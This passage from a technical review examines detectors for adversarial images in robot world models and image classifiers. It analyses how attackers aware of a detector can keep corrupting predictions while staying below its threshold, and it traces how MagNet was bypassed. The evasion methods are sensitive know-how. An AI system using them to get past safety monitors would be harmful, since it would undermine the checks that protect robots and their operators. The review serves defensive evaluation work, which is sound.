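Chen and colleagues do not state which end of the time scale is noise, and both conventions are in use for LingBot-VA. Li, Zhang and colleagues put noise at 0 and data at 1. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also attacks LingBot-VA, describes action sampling with noise at 1 and data at 0. Under the first convention, the three settings label the network's input as almost clean. Under the second, they label it as 80% to 97% noise, and the network's output would then reveal little about fine defects. Chen and colleagues describe the settings as small noise levels, so they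 very probably use the first convention.

The published algorithm does not add noise to the future before testing it, but the text does not rule out that the detector did so in practice. The clean baseline of 0.369 is some indirect evidence that it did not, assuming that the reported length is an average per value. If the detector had mixed in noise of unit size, a network that recovered the noise would return velocities with an average size of about 1 or more per value, well above the baseline.

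To save time in deployment, Li, Zhang and colleagues stop denoising LingBot-VA's predicted video at t = 0.6 and let the action part work from the unfinished result. If a detector checked this unfinished video at t = 0.8 or above, the network's noise level would be set lower than the video's actual noise. The robot would have to finish the prediction first and then run three more passes through the video network, when the prediction itself takes only three steps.

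Another difficulty is that the network scores its own predictions. An ideal model, sampled carefully, should produce a future at which its own velocity is short, whether or not the camera image was altered. The long velocities under attack show that this fails, for at least two possible reasons. The future may be off the manifold, as Chen and colleagues believe. Or, if the network still receives the altered image during scoring, the image may distort the score directly. Scoring a future predicted from a clean image alongside an altered image, and the reverse, would distinguish the two explanations. Alrasheed and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring with a separate network that wasn't trained on the world model's predictions.

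### What eight tasks can show

The detector did much better than the simpler checks:

| Measure | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, size of the predicted future | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| AUC, simple corruption check | 0.5 to 0.62 | not reported | 0.86 |
| AUC, denoiser self-consistency | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attacks caught at 5% false alarms, denoiser self-consistency | 62% | 100% | 100% |

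Chen and colleagues give a sample size of eight, and their figures match it. Pairing eight clean futures with eight attacked ones gives 64 pairs, and an AUC of 0.89 requires exactly 57 of them to be ranked correctly. Catching five of the eight attacks gives 62.5%. With only eight clean futures, a 5% limit on false alarms puts the threshold above every clean score.

Together, the two figures show that five of the eight futures corrupted by the weakest attack outscored all eight clean ones, which accounts for 40 correct pairs. The other three scored higher in 17 of their 24 comparisons with clean futures, but they still fell among the clean scores, where a threshold can't separate them. With five of eight caught, an exact 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 24% to 91%.

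The detector ranked the inputs perfectly at the two larger budgets. As the previous section showed, chance is a poor explanation for a perfect ranking in samples of this size, but eight clean futures can establish little about false alarms. The small sample also limits the controls. With eight inputs on each side, an uninformative measure has an expected AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the results for the size of the future rule out a strong effect of size but not a modest one.

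The pattern across budgets makes sense if the detector works as described, since a stronger attack moves the predicted future further and leaves more for the denoiser to undo. It also means the AUC of 1.0 in the abstract applies to the attacks that are easier to detect. A careful attacker would use the smallest change that works, and Chen and colleagues report that a budget of 0.1 is enough to change a verifier's verdict.

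### The safety gate that fell from 1.00 to 0.771

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also built a safety gate that uses the denoiser to decide whether a predicted future is fit to act on. In a pilot with a sample of three, the gate had an AUC of 1.00, and the attack appeared to cause a catastrophic loss of successful runs. With a sample of 179, the AUC fell to 0.771 and the loss was much milder. They report the larger study's figure and withdraw the stronger claim.

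The pilot was not strong evidence. If it compared three clean cases with three attacked ones, a gate no better than chance would rank them perfectly one time in twenty. If clean and attacked scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a gate with a true AUC of 0.771 would do so more than a quarter of the time, yet it would catch only about 28% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The gate's AUC of 0.771 is harder to relate to the detector's AUC of 1.0. The gate's sample of 179 seems to count simulated robot runs, but the paper explains very little about how a run's many predictions become one score, or whether the AUC separates clean runs from attacked ones or something else, such as successful runs from failed ones. Sampling luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A detector with a true AUC of 0.771 would rank eight clean and eight attacked futures perfectly only about 1% of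 the time, and Chen and colleagues got a perfect ranking at two budgets. The gate and the detector were probably tested under different conditions. If so, the gate's figure may be the better guide to performance in a working robot, where the scene changes from moment to moment.

Chen and colleagues report that the attack lowered the "effective" success rate by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the false-alarm rate they allowed. Presumably a run counts as effective only if the gate lets it proceed. Since the controller usually completes the task despite a corrupted prediction, many of the gate's correct alarms would stop runs that would have succeeded. An attacker who wants to halt a robot and doesn't mind being noticed could do so by setting off the detector.

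The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the same kind of measurement is used to show both that the attack does harm and that a defender can detect it. Chen and colleagues' main evidence comes from a verifier based on the denoiser. They set aside a verifier based on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, because it was unreliable at the resolution of the decoded predictions.

### Where the robot failed

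Corrupted predictions barely affected a robot that carried out its controller's movements without a planner or a gate. It succeeded 97.8% of the time with clean inputs and 96.6% of the time when the attacker corrupted the prediction at a budget of 0.8. Chen and colleagues treat this as the reason to study oracles. They reason that since the controller is robust, the danger must lie in whatever else relies on the prediction.

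Later work suggests that the robustness depends on the attacker's goal. Dai and colleagues optimised one fixed change, of at most 4/255, to push the robot's movements in a chosen direction. LingBot-VA then succeeded in only 2% to 11% of runs, depending on the group of tasks, in a simulated benchmark where Li, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.5%. When Dai and colleagues restored the clean predicted future inside the model, 83% of the push disappeared. The prediction therefore strongly influences this model's movements, but moving it as far as possible from the clean one is an inefficient way to exploit that influence.

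Chen and colleagues' own attack made a robot fail in only one setting, which used LaDi-WM, a different world model based on diffusion. They added a planner that considered four candidate movements every five steps, predicted the outcome of each and chose the best. On a single task, with 20 runs per condition, the robot succeeded 11 times with clean images. At a budget of 0.01, it succeeded 14 times with random noise and once under attack. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

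In a follow-up experiment at a budget of 0.06, Chen and colleagues gave the altered image only to the planner's scoring step, and the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, as often as with clean images. When they gave it only to the execution step, which carries out the movement, the robot never succeeded. So, at least at that budget, relying on the planner's predictions did not cause the failures. The execution step uses the image directly and also refines the movement with a prediction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these two uses, because both depend on the same image and encoder. If the failures come from the direct use of the image, a detector that examines predicted futures is checking the wrong part of the system.

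### Tests that are missing

Chen and colleagues did not report how the detector performs on the LaDi-WM attacks or on RynnVLA-002, the third model they attacked. All the AUCs for denoiser self-consistency come from LingBot-VA. LaDi-WM also works by removing noise, so a version of the test should be possible there. It would be informative because the attack that defeated the robot used budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, while the smallest budget the detector was tested on was 0.1. The two models may not measure budgets in the same way, but this gap is a reason to doubt that the detector would catch the attacks that matter most.

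They also did not run the detector on futures from targeted attacks. Even a steering attempt that falls short changes the prediction, and whether the changed prediction is on or off the manifold bears directly on their explanation. Low detection scores for partly steered futures would suggest that better steering could evade the detector.

Perhaps the most useful missing control is to run the detector on futures predicted from images with random noise. In the sweep above, noise at a budget of 0.8 corrupted the future by 0.266, nearly as much as the attack did at 0.2, where the detector's ranking was perfect. Low detection scores on the noisy futures would mean the detector is responding to something specific to attacks, while high scores would mean it is closer to a general alarm for poor predictions. A general alarm could still be useful, since a planner shouldn't rely on a prediction spoiled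 by noise either, but operators would need to know that a dirty lens or a bad video link would set it off. Much weaker noise may matter too, since Dai and colleagues found that plain noise of at most 4/255 displaced LingBot-VA's predicted future by 40% of its length.

Attacks that leave the prediction mostly unchanged are a separate gap. Li, Yang and Wang disturbed the movements of other robot models while penalising any change to the predicted future, and one model's success rate fell from 98.1% to 63.0%. Under a similar version of Dai and colleagues' attack, LingBot-VA's predicted future shifted by 46%, barely more than under noise, and the robot succeeded in 6% to 14% of runs. Both groups discuss Chen and colleagues' study, but neither tested its denoiser-based detector against these attacks. No revised version of the study or independent rerun of its detector seems to have appeared.

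Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since attacked this family of models on a real robot arm. In *TAPDreamer*, they used a small patch in the camera's view to cut one model's success rate from 92% to 0% and another's from 80% to 20%. They did not test a detector of this kind. On a real robot, the clean scores would also have to stay low through changes of lighting, motion blur and unfamiliar objects, and eight simulated tasks are unlikely to cover any of these.

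## The world-model detector against an attacker who knows it

The perfect AUC in the robot study came from attacks that ignored the detector. Chen and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, who tries to corrupt the predicted future while keeping the detection score low. Anyone who has the world model has nearly everything this attacker needs, because the detector has no parameters of its own. The attacker combines the two goals into one quantity and maximises it:

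corruption − λ × detection score.

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and at a large λ the attacker cares about little else. Chen and colleagues tried four values on four tasks:

| λ | Corruption | Mean detection score | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 0.562 | 1.00 | 16 of 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.407 | 0.88 | 14 of 16 |
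| 2 | 0.156 | 0.345 | 0.31 | 5 of 16 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.337 | 0.06 | 1 of 16 |

For comparison, clean futures have a mean detection score of 0.369. Chen and colleagues do not publish the counts in the last column, but four clean and four attacked futures make 16 pairs, and the counts match the AUCs. They also don't state the budget. It was probably 0.2, because their other experiments at that budget produced corruption of 0.266 and 0.282, close to the 0.279 in the first row.

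### The argument that evasion means giving up corruption

Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence holds because the attacker can escape detection only by no longer corrupting the prediction. They regard an unnatural future as part of the harm, so an attacker who made the future look natural again would be repairing the prediction. The only other way to evade detection would be to produce a false future that looks natural, which the researchers had failed to do when they tried to steer between scenes. Many other detectors rely on a side effect of the attack, such as an odd statistical pattern in the pixels, which an attacker may be able to remove while keeping the harm.

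The table partly fits this account, since each increase in λ lowered both the detection score and the corruption. But if corruption is what the detector responds to, two attacks that corrupt the future equally should be about equally easy to detect, and the published figures suggest they are not. An uninformed attack at a budget of 0.1 caused corruption of about 0.20, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.89. For the informed attacker, linear interpolation between the rows for λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, at corruption of about 0.18. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of tasks, but it suggests that the detection score depends heavily on how an attacker corrupts the future as well as on how much.

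### How much corruption survives

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 removed 80% of the detection score's excess over the clean mean but only 14% of the corruption. (Chen and colleagues do not report this calculation or the others below, which use their published table.) At λ = 0.5, two of the 16 pairs were in the wrong order, so a threshold above every clean score would have caught three of the four attacked futures if both errors involved the same one, and two otherwise.

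At λ = 2, the same threshold would have caught at most one attacked future. The attack still caused 56% as much corruption as it did when ignoring the detector, which is about 12 times the 0.013 that random noise causes at a budget of 0.2. The detection score was below the clean mean of 0.369, so the attacker had lowered it more than necessary. Interpolating to the point where the attacked futures match the clean mean gives corruption of about 0.19, or 68% of what the attacker achieved when ignoring the detector.

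(The previous section's table of budgets overstated the effect of random noise. Its last column holds a different measurement, namely how far the attack moves the model's encoding of the current camera frame. The correct figures for noise are 0.004, 0.012, 0.040 and 0.110, which make the attack about 50 times as strong as noise at a budget of 0.1 and 5 times as strong at 0.8. Even the strongest noise in that sweep corrupted the future less than the weakest attack did.)

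Four tasks are too few for firm conclusions either way. A detector whose scores were unrelated to the attack would rank five or fewer of the 16 pairs correctly about a quarter of the time, so the AUC of 0.31 is not good evidence that the detector is worse than chance at λ = 2. Catching at most one attack in four is also consistent with a true detection rate as high as 75%. The interpolated figures assume that corruption and detection score change linearly between two settings, and they rest on averages that may hide large differences between tasks. The table does not support the claim that corruption and detectability disappear together, because its averages show detectability disappearing first.

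### Whether the remaining corruption matters

Nobody has measured what the surviving corruption would do to a planner. Chen and colleagues' simplest verifier rejects a future when its cosine similarity to the clean one falls below a cut-off, which they set at 0.9 and at 0.8. Attacked futures at λ = 2 have an average similarity of 0.844, which fails the 0.9 cut-off but passes the 0.8 one. As they point out, this verifier measures the same quantity that the attack changes, so its results are weak evidence about harm.

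They also built a more independent verifier, which compares a predicted future with clean examples from each task and picks the most similar task. It was always right on clean futures. When the attack had a budget of 0.2 and made no attempt to avoid detection, the verifier picked the wrong task in only 12% of cases. Even full corruption therefore seldom made one task look like another, and a milder version might have no effect on a planner.

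In another test, however, Chen and colleagues attacked a single camera image to make LingBot-VA predict the future that belonged to a different instruction in the same scene. The attack moved the prediction about halfway to that future. Across a range of budgets, it fooled a verifier five times out of five, compared with one in five for random noise. The clean futures for the two instructions had a similarity of about 0.89, which corresponds to a corruption of 0.11. A prediction that the robot will carry out the wrong instruction can therefore score lower on their corruption scale than the attack at λ = 2.

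The target in that experiment is also a natural future, since the model predicts it from an unaltered image. If the attacker reached it exactly, a detector that checks only the predicted future would have no basis for flagging it. The experiment used only one image, which is very little evidence, and the attack got only halfway to the target, where the future may still look unnatural. But this seems the most promising route for an attacker. It doesn't conflict with the failure to steer between scenes, because the two futures here start much closer together.

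The corruption scale also makes the attacker appear to give up more than it does. The distance between two futures of equal length grows with the square root of corruption, so when corruption falls by 77% between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the distance falls by only about half, from 75% of the future's length to 36%.

A planner only compares candidates, so its sensitivity can't be inferred from either number. Suppose it rates two movements at 0.80 and 0.60 by how close their predicted outcomes come to the goal. An attack that lowers both ratings by 0.3 leaves the choice unchanged, while one that lowers only the first by 0.25 reverses it. To find out whether attacks that evade the detector are still useful to the attacker, a tester would have to record how often attacks below the detector's threshold change the planner's choice. The only planner in the study used a different world model, and corrupting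 only the planner's scoring step did no measurable harm.

### Raising an alarm for low scores too

At λ = 8, 15 of the 16 pairs of attacked and clean futures were in reverse order, so three of the four attacked futures scored below every clean one. A two-sided threshold, which flags unusually low scores as well as high ones, would have caught those three. At λ = 2, such a threshold could have caught anywhere from none to three of the four, depending on how the five correctly ordered pairs were distributed. The published AUC doesn't show that distribution.

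The scores fall this low, though, because the attacker's formula rewards every further reduction, even after the detector has stopped flagging the input. An attacker who knew about the lower limit would aim for the middle of the clean range instead. By the interpolation above, an attacker who matched the clean mean would keep corruption of about 0.19, more than at λ = 2. A two-sided threshold would then catch the attacks that had given up the most corruption and miss those that had kept more. If clean scores lie in a very narrow band, the attacker would have to land in it on every prediction, which is harder than matching it on average, but Chen and colleagues don't report the spread of the clean scores.

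### The same pattern in image classification

Kalita and Singh found a similar trade-off with their consistency detector for images. At a budget of 8/255, a heavy weight on evasion lowered the AUC to 0.05 and the attack's success rate to 9%. The results at 4/255 were similar. With no weight on evasion, 98% of attacks succeeded and the AUC was 0.81. A light weight lowered these to 70% and 0.67, and a heavy weight lowered them to 6% and 0.09.

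The figures of 0.09 and 0.05 understate the detector's performance, because over 90% of the attacked images in those tests had failed to change the classifier's answer. Most of the images counted as misses were therefore harmless. When Kalita and Singh used the consistency score to separate wrong answers from right ones among the attacked images, the AUC was at least 0.79 for every weight, so the few attacks that fooled the classifier still tended to look unstable. This is better evidence than the robot study that the attacker's goals conflict, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, whereas nobody knows how much corruption a planner can tolerate.

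Kalita and Singh nevertheless do not claim robustness. They used one attack formula with 20 steps on four models, and write that stronger or differently weighted attacks may break the trade-off. They tested no weights between the light one, where most attacks succeeded, and the heavy one, where almost none did. Chen and colleagues also tested no values between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the range in which their detector stopped working, but they present the defence as holding against informed attackers.

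### What a convincing test needs

A test of a security claim starts with a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that no experiment could contradict the claim without such a statement. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract by querying the system. They consider tests with uninformed attackers to be of very limited use. For a robot, the statement should also specify the harm. How corrupted the prediction is would be a poor measure of that harm, and some attackers may deliberately avoid corrupting it, as Li and colleagues did in *BadWAM*.

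The test also needs a strong attack, and optimizing a weighted sum of two goals often produces a weak one. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call this problem "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The attacker only needs to get past the detector's threshold, but the sum keeps rewarding lower scores beyond that point, which uses up a limited perturbation budget that could have gone toward fooling the model. The rows for λ = 2 and λ = 8 in the robot study look like examples, since their mean detection scores are below that of clean futures. If so, the table overstates how much evading the detector weakens the attack. A suitable λ may exist for each input, but the attacker doesn't know it in advance, and the best value may change during the search.

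Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors with an attack designed to avoid this waste. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and also escaped a detector set to flag 5% of clean images. At a budget of 0.01, the results differed greatly from those in the original papers:

| What the detector examines | Attack success in the original evaluation | Attack success in the new evaluation |
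|---|---|---|
| Traces of patterns planted to lure attackers | 2% | 100% |
| Internal values of the classifier | at most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

For the last detector, they used their own reimplementation with a simpler final stage, so that result is less direct. Their measure is as useful as their attack. It counts only inputs that achieve both goals at a stated false-alarm rate, which avoids the problem in Kalita and Singh's figures, where failed attacks dominate the AUC. The equivalent for the robot would be the share of attacks that change the planner's choice and stay below a threshold fixed on clean futures.

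Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that testers should run many attacks and count the best one for each input. Chen and colleagues instead averaged over the tasks at each λ. A real attacker could choose a different λ for each scene, keeping whichever result corrupted the future most without raising an alarm. The defender could therefore do considerably worse than any row of the table shows.

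Testing a defence against an informed attacker does not guarantee that the test was adequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had tested an informed attacker, yet the new attacks substantially weakened all thirteen defences, including the generative classifier that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed in 2019. The original attacks often failed because they optimised the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues advise choosing a quantity for which every improvement makes the attack more likely to succeed, and keeping it as simple as possible so that failures are easy to diagnose.

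One of the thirteen defenses, built by Hu and colleagues in 2019, relied like the robot detector on a supposed conflict between two requirements. A classifier's answer for an ordinary image survives random noise, but a deliberate attack can change it in a few steps. Hu and colleagues assumed that an attacked image could have one of these properties but not both. Their own informed attack combined four goals in a single formula, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once. A simpler search found images with both properties and reduced the classifier's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs to 0% without raising any alarms, which showed that the apparent conflict came from a weakness in the attack formula. Chen and colleagues' claim that the two goals "cannot both be met" is of the same kind, and the evidence for it so far comes from one formula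 and four tasks.

A defence can partly survive a better attack. Another of the thirteen used a separate detector for each class, and its designers had tested it with an informed attack that Tramèr and colleagues considered well motivated. But that attack wasted effort on raising the scores of all the wrong classes when only one mattered. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-positive rate. Doubling the number of attack steps and restarting the search ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which is reasonable evidence that they had come close to the worst case. Chen and colleagues report no such check, so a reader can't tell whether the corruption at each λ is the most an attacker could achieve or just the point where the search stopped.

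Some recent detectors are designed to limit the false-alarm rate. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and sets the threshold so that clean batches raise an alarm no more often than a chosen rate. Zhou and colleagues varied the batch size from 10 to 80 and the attacked share from 20% to 100%, and report that the method also withstood an attack they designed with knowledge of the detector. Because the method compares the spread of the images' features, it could still catch an attacker who matched only the clean average. A robot might pool successive predictions in the same way, but these resemble each other, and the false-alarm guarantee assumes that clean inputs are interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues also note that harmless changes in the data can set off the alarm.

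No standard attack can establish whether the robot detector withstands an attacker who knows it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so testers have to design the attack around the particular defence. Bryniarski and colleagues likewise discourage applying their method blindly. For this detector, an obvious starting point is the natural but false futures within a single scene, the one case where Chen and colleagues succeeded at steering.

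## MagNet, the autoencoder detector of 2017

The world-model detector has faced one informed attack, which its own designers built. MagNet, an older detector based on the same idea, has a much longer record. Meng and Chen (2017) built it to defend image classifiers. They trained autoencoders only on clean images and, relying on the off-manifold conjecture, used reconstruction error to estimate an image's distance from the manifold.

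MagNet rejects an image that seems far from the manifold. It passes every other image through an autoencoder called the reformer and gives the classifier the rebuilt version, which should lie closer to the manifold than the input. The name comes from the way a magnet pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

### How MagNet works

The simpler of MagNet's two types of detector uses only the distance between an image x and the autoencoder's output, ae(x). Meng and Chen measured this distance with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in pixel values, and with the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, which gives extra weight to large changes in a few pixels.

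Meng and Chen set the threshold using only clean images. They held back 5,000 of them from training and chose a threshold that would flag at most a set share. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used two error-based detectors and allowed each a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or five images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they used one error-based detector and allowed a rate of 0.5%.

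An attack can fool a classifier while leaving the reconstruction error small. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with its probabilities for ae(x). The two should nearly agree for a clean image, because the autoencoder barely changes it. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

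where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and KL(P‖M) is the sum of Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) over the classes. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they share no class.

A very confident classifier can give almost the same probabilities before and after reconstruction even when its raw class scores change a lot, so Meng and Chen divided the scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before computing the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and their raw scores differ by 20 before reconstruction and by 8 after it. The probabilities of the favoured class are then 1.0000 and 0.9997. At a temperature of 10, they become 0.88 and 0.69. Each divergence detector is allowed to flag 1% of the held-back images. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the three CIFAR-10 detectors together may flag up to 2.5%.

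Meng and Chen did not claim to stop an attacker who knows the defence's trained weights. To counter such an attacker, they trained several autoencoders, with a term in the training objective that rewarded differences between them, and picked one at random for each session or even each image. In a test on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders, an attack tuned to one of them reduced accuracy to about 0% when the defender used the same one, but accuracy stayed above 90% when the defender used another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what a one-in-eight chance of a match would produce. The test left out the detectors because the attack could handle only one network at a time, so Meng and Chen never tested the complete system against an attacker who took it into account.

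### The original results

Meng and Chen counted an attacked image as a success for MagNet if a detector flagged it or the classifier labelled the rebuilt version correctly. They reported no AUC, and this combined count doesn't show how well the detectors work alone. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about MagNet.

On MNIST, MagNet scored above 99% against nine of ten attacks. But six of the attacks were weak, since the undefended classifier still labelled 72% to 97% of the images correctly. The four more informative attacks were DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer, and three versions of an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which Meng and Chen considered the most powerful available.

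| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, small straight-line distance | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, small largest change | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels changed | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images slightly for MNIST, from 99.4% to 99.1%, and more for CIFAR-10, from 90.6% to 86.8%.

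The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which controls how strongly the classifier must favour the wrong label. Higher settings require larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired most images at low settings and the detectors caught most at high ones. Performance dipped in between but stayed above 80%. At these middle settings, the changes were becoming too large to repair but were still hard to detect. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

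### Carlini and Wagner's refutation

That caution proved justified in November 2017, when Carlini and Wagner, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet with its detectors in place. Their attacker knew the design but not the trained weights, the situation the random choice of autoencoder was meant to handle. For each of 1,000 test images per dataset, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier output it.

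| Dataset | Attack success against MagNet | Mean L2 change, no defence | Mean L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

By these figures, the attacker had to change images 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10 with MagNet in place, though Carlini and Wagner themselves summarize the increase as about 30%. A change of 0.45, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would still move each by only about 0.008, or 2/255 of the range. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their settings and expected that tuning them would reduce the distances further.

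Choosing the autoencoder at random gave almost no protection. Meng and Chen had found that an attack tuned to one autoencoder rarely worked on another, but they had tested only an attack that was not designed to transfer between autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner fooled autoencoders whose weights they had never seen.

### Attacks that ignored MagNet and still passed

An attacker can bypass MagNet without knowing it is there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the L2 distance small, with one that also keeps the L1 distance small. Penalising the L1 distance tends to remove tiny changes to unimportant pixels and concentrate the attack in fewer places. On 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images, the L1-based attack bypassed MagNet 90% of the time at its best setting, against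 10% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 80% and 52%.

The L1-based attack made larger changes than the older attack, with a mean L2 distance of 2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST and 0.81 against 0.13 on CIFAR-10. These figures may be unreliable, because many of the L1 distances listed beside them are smaller than the L2 distances, which is mathematically impossible for the same change. Size alone can't explain the MNIST result, because the older attack never bypassed MagNet more than about 10% of the time, even at higher confidence settings that made its changes larger.

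Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the published results. On CIFAR-10, their copy let through 52% of the older attack's images, whereas Meng and Chen's results imply less than 20%. The L1-based attack might therefore have done worse against the original.

On MNIST, adding two divergence detectors to MagNet cut the L1-based attack's best success rate from 90% to 56%. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of three raised the rate to 94% on both datasets, although it improved the defence against the older attack. A larger autoencoder reproduces clean images more faithfully, but it may also reproduce more of the adversarial perturbation.

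### The detector without the reformer

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, and *MEAD* (2022) later tested MagNet's detectors separately from its reformer, using attacks that did not take MagNet into account. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues used a stricter measure. They attacked each image in several ways and counted it as detected only if the detector caught every version that fooled the classifier.

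| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Squeezing*, attacks caught | 92% at 0.40% false alarms | 50% at 1.28% false alarms |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, attacks caught | 79% at 0.20% false alarms | 10% at 0.77% false alarms |
| Granese and colleagues, mean AUC | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The three comparisons used different attacks, so their rows are not directly comparable, but in all three MagNet detected attacks much less well on photographs than on digits. In Granese and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of attacks would also have flagged 70% of clean images. The AUC was about 0.5 for attacks that limited the L1 or L2 distance and about 0.8 for attacks that limited the change to any one value, though some of the latter allowed changes as large as half the pixel range.

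Aldahdooh and colleagues' average detection rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 also overstates how well MagNet works, because it comes mostly from two attacks. For 14 of the 18 attacks they tried, MagNet flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 200 classes, it caught 1.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, barely better than chance.

### Whether the measure failed or the conjecture did

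When an attack gets through MagNet, the classifier mislabels the autoencoder's output as well as the original image. If that output lies on the manifold, the classifier makes errors on the manifold, as the network trained on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres did. If it lies off the manifold, the autoencoder has failed to return the image to ordinary data. Meng and Chen's definition of an adversarial example excludes naturally occurring images, so they treated errors on the manifold as ordinary test errors.

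There is good evidence that the autoencoder was at fault on photographs. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, which can move an image by an L2 distance of up to 3.5, nearly eight times the change that Carlini and Wagner needed. The detector flagged 0.66% of these images and 0.77% of clean ones. A perturbation of that size is unlikely to leave a photograph on the manifold, so the reconstruction error was probably not measuring distance from the manifold. The detector caught every image when a single-step attack used a budget of 32/255. Reconstruction error probably varies so much among clean photographs that only a very large perturbation stands out.

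The design of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder makes this failure less surprising. It has three layers, each of which computes a pixel's new values from a three-by-three block, so each output pixel depends on only a seven-by-seven patch of the image. The network has roughly 250 trainable weights, and its middle layers hold as many numbers as the image, so it does not have to compress anything. Its output can reflect a clash between neighbouring pixels, but not whether the whole picture looks like a dog or a ship. Its error is therefore closer to a measure of local roughness than to a distance from the set of natural images.

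The first section's link between reconstruction error and the gradient of the log density holds for autoencoders trained to remove noise, so it does not apply to all of MagNet. Meng and Chen trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder to remove noise of size 0.025, but they added no noise for MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner found a similar weakness in APE-GAN, a related defence that repairs images with a generative network. Their attacked images were a mean distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the repair increased this to 5.8. A true projection onto a curved manifold could occasionally increase the distance, but they concluded that the attack had caused the network to make the images worse. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) report that an attacker can also use imperceptible changes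 to raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error rather than lower it.

On MNIST, the reconstruction error was much more informative, perhaps because a stray grey mark stands out on a plain black background. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded 99% of the time, so misclassified images with acceptable reconstruction errors must be common near real digits. It is unknown whether those images lie on the manifold, because the only evidence that they do is their low reconstruction error, which may not be a reliable measure.

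MagNet's defeat is therefore stronger evidence about small autoencoders than about the off-manifold conjecture. A better model of natural images might detect perturbations that MagNet's networks copied, and later detectors use diffusion models for this reason. But the size of the attack would still limit detection. A misclassified image 0.45 from a real photograph is at most 0.45 from the manifold, if the photograph lies on it. Even a perfect measure of distance could flag such an image reliably only if clean photographs scatter around the manifold by less than that. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) still lists MagNet among the detectors that informed attackers routinely bypass.

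## Diffusion-model scores as detectors of altered photographs

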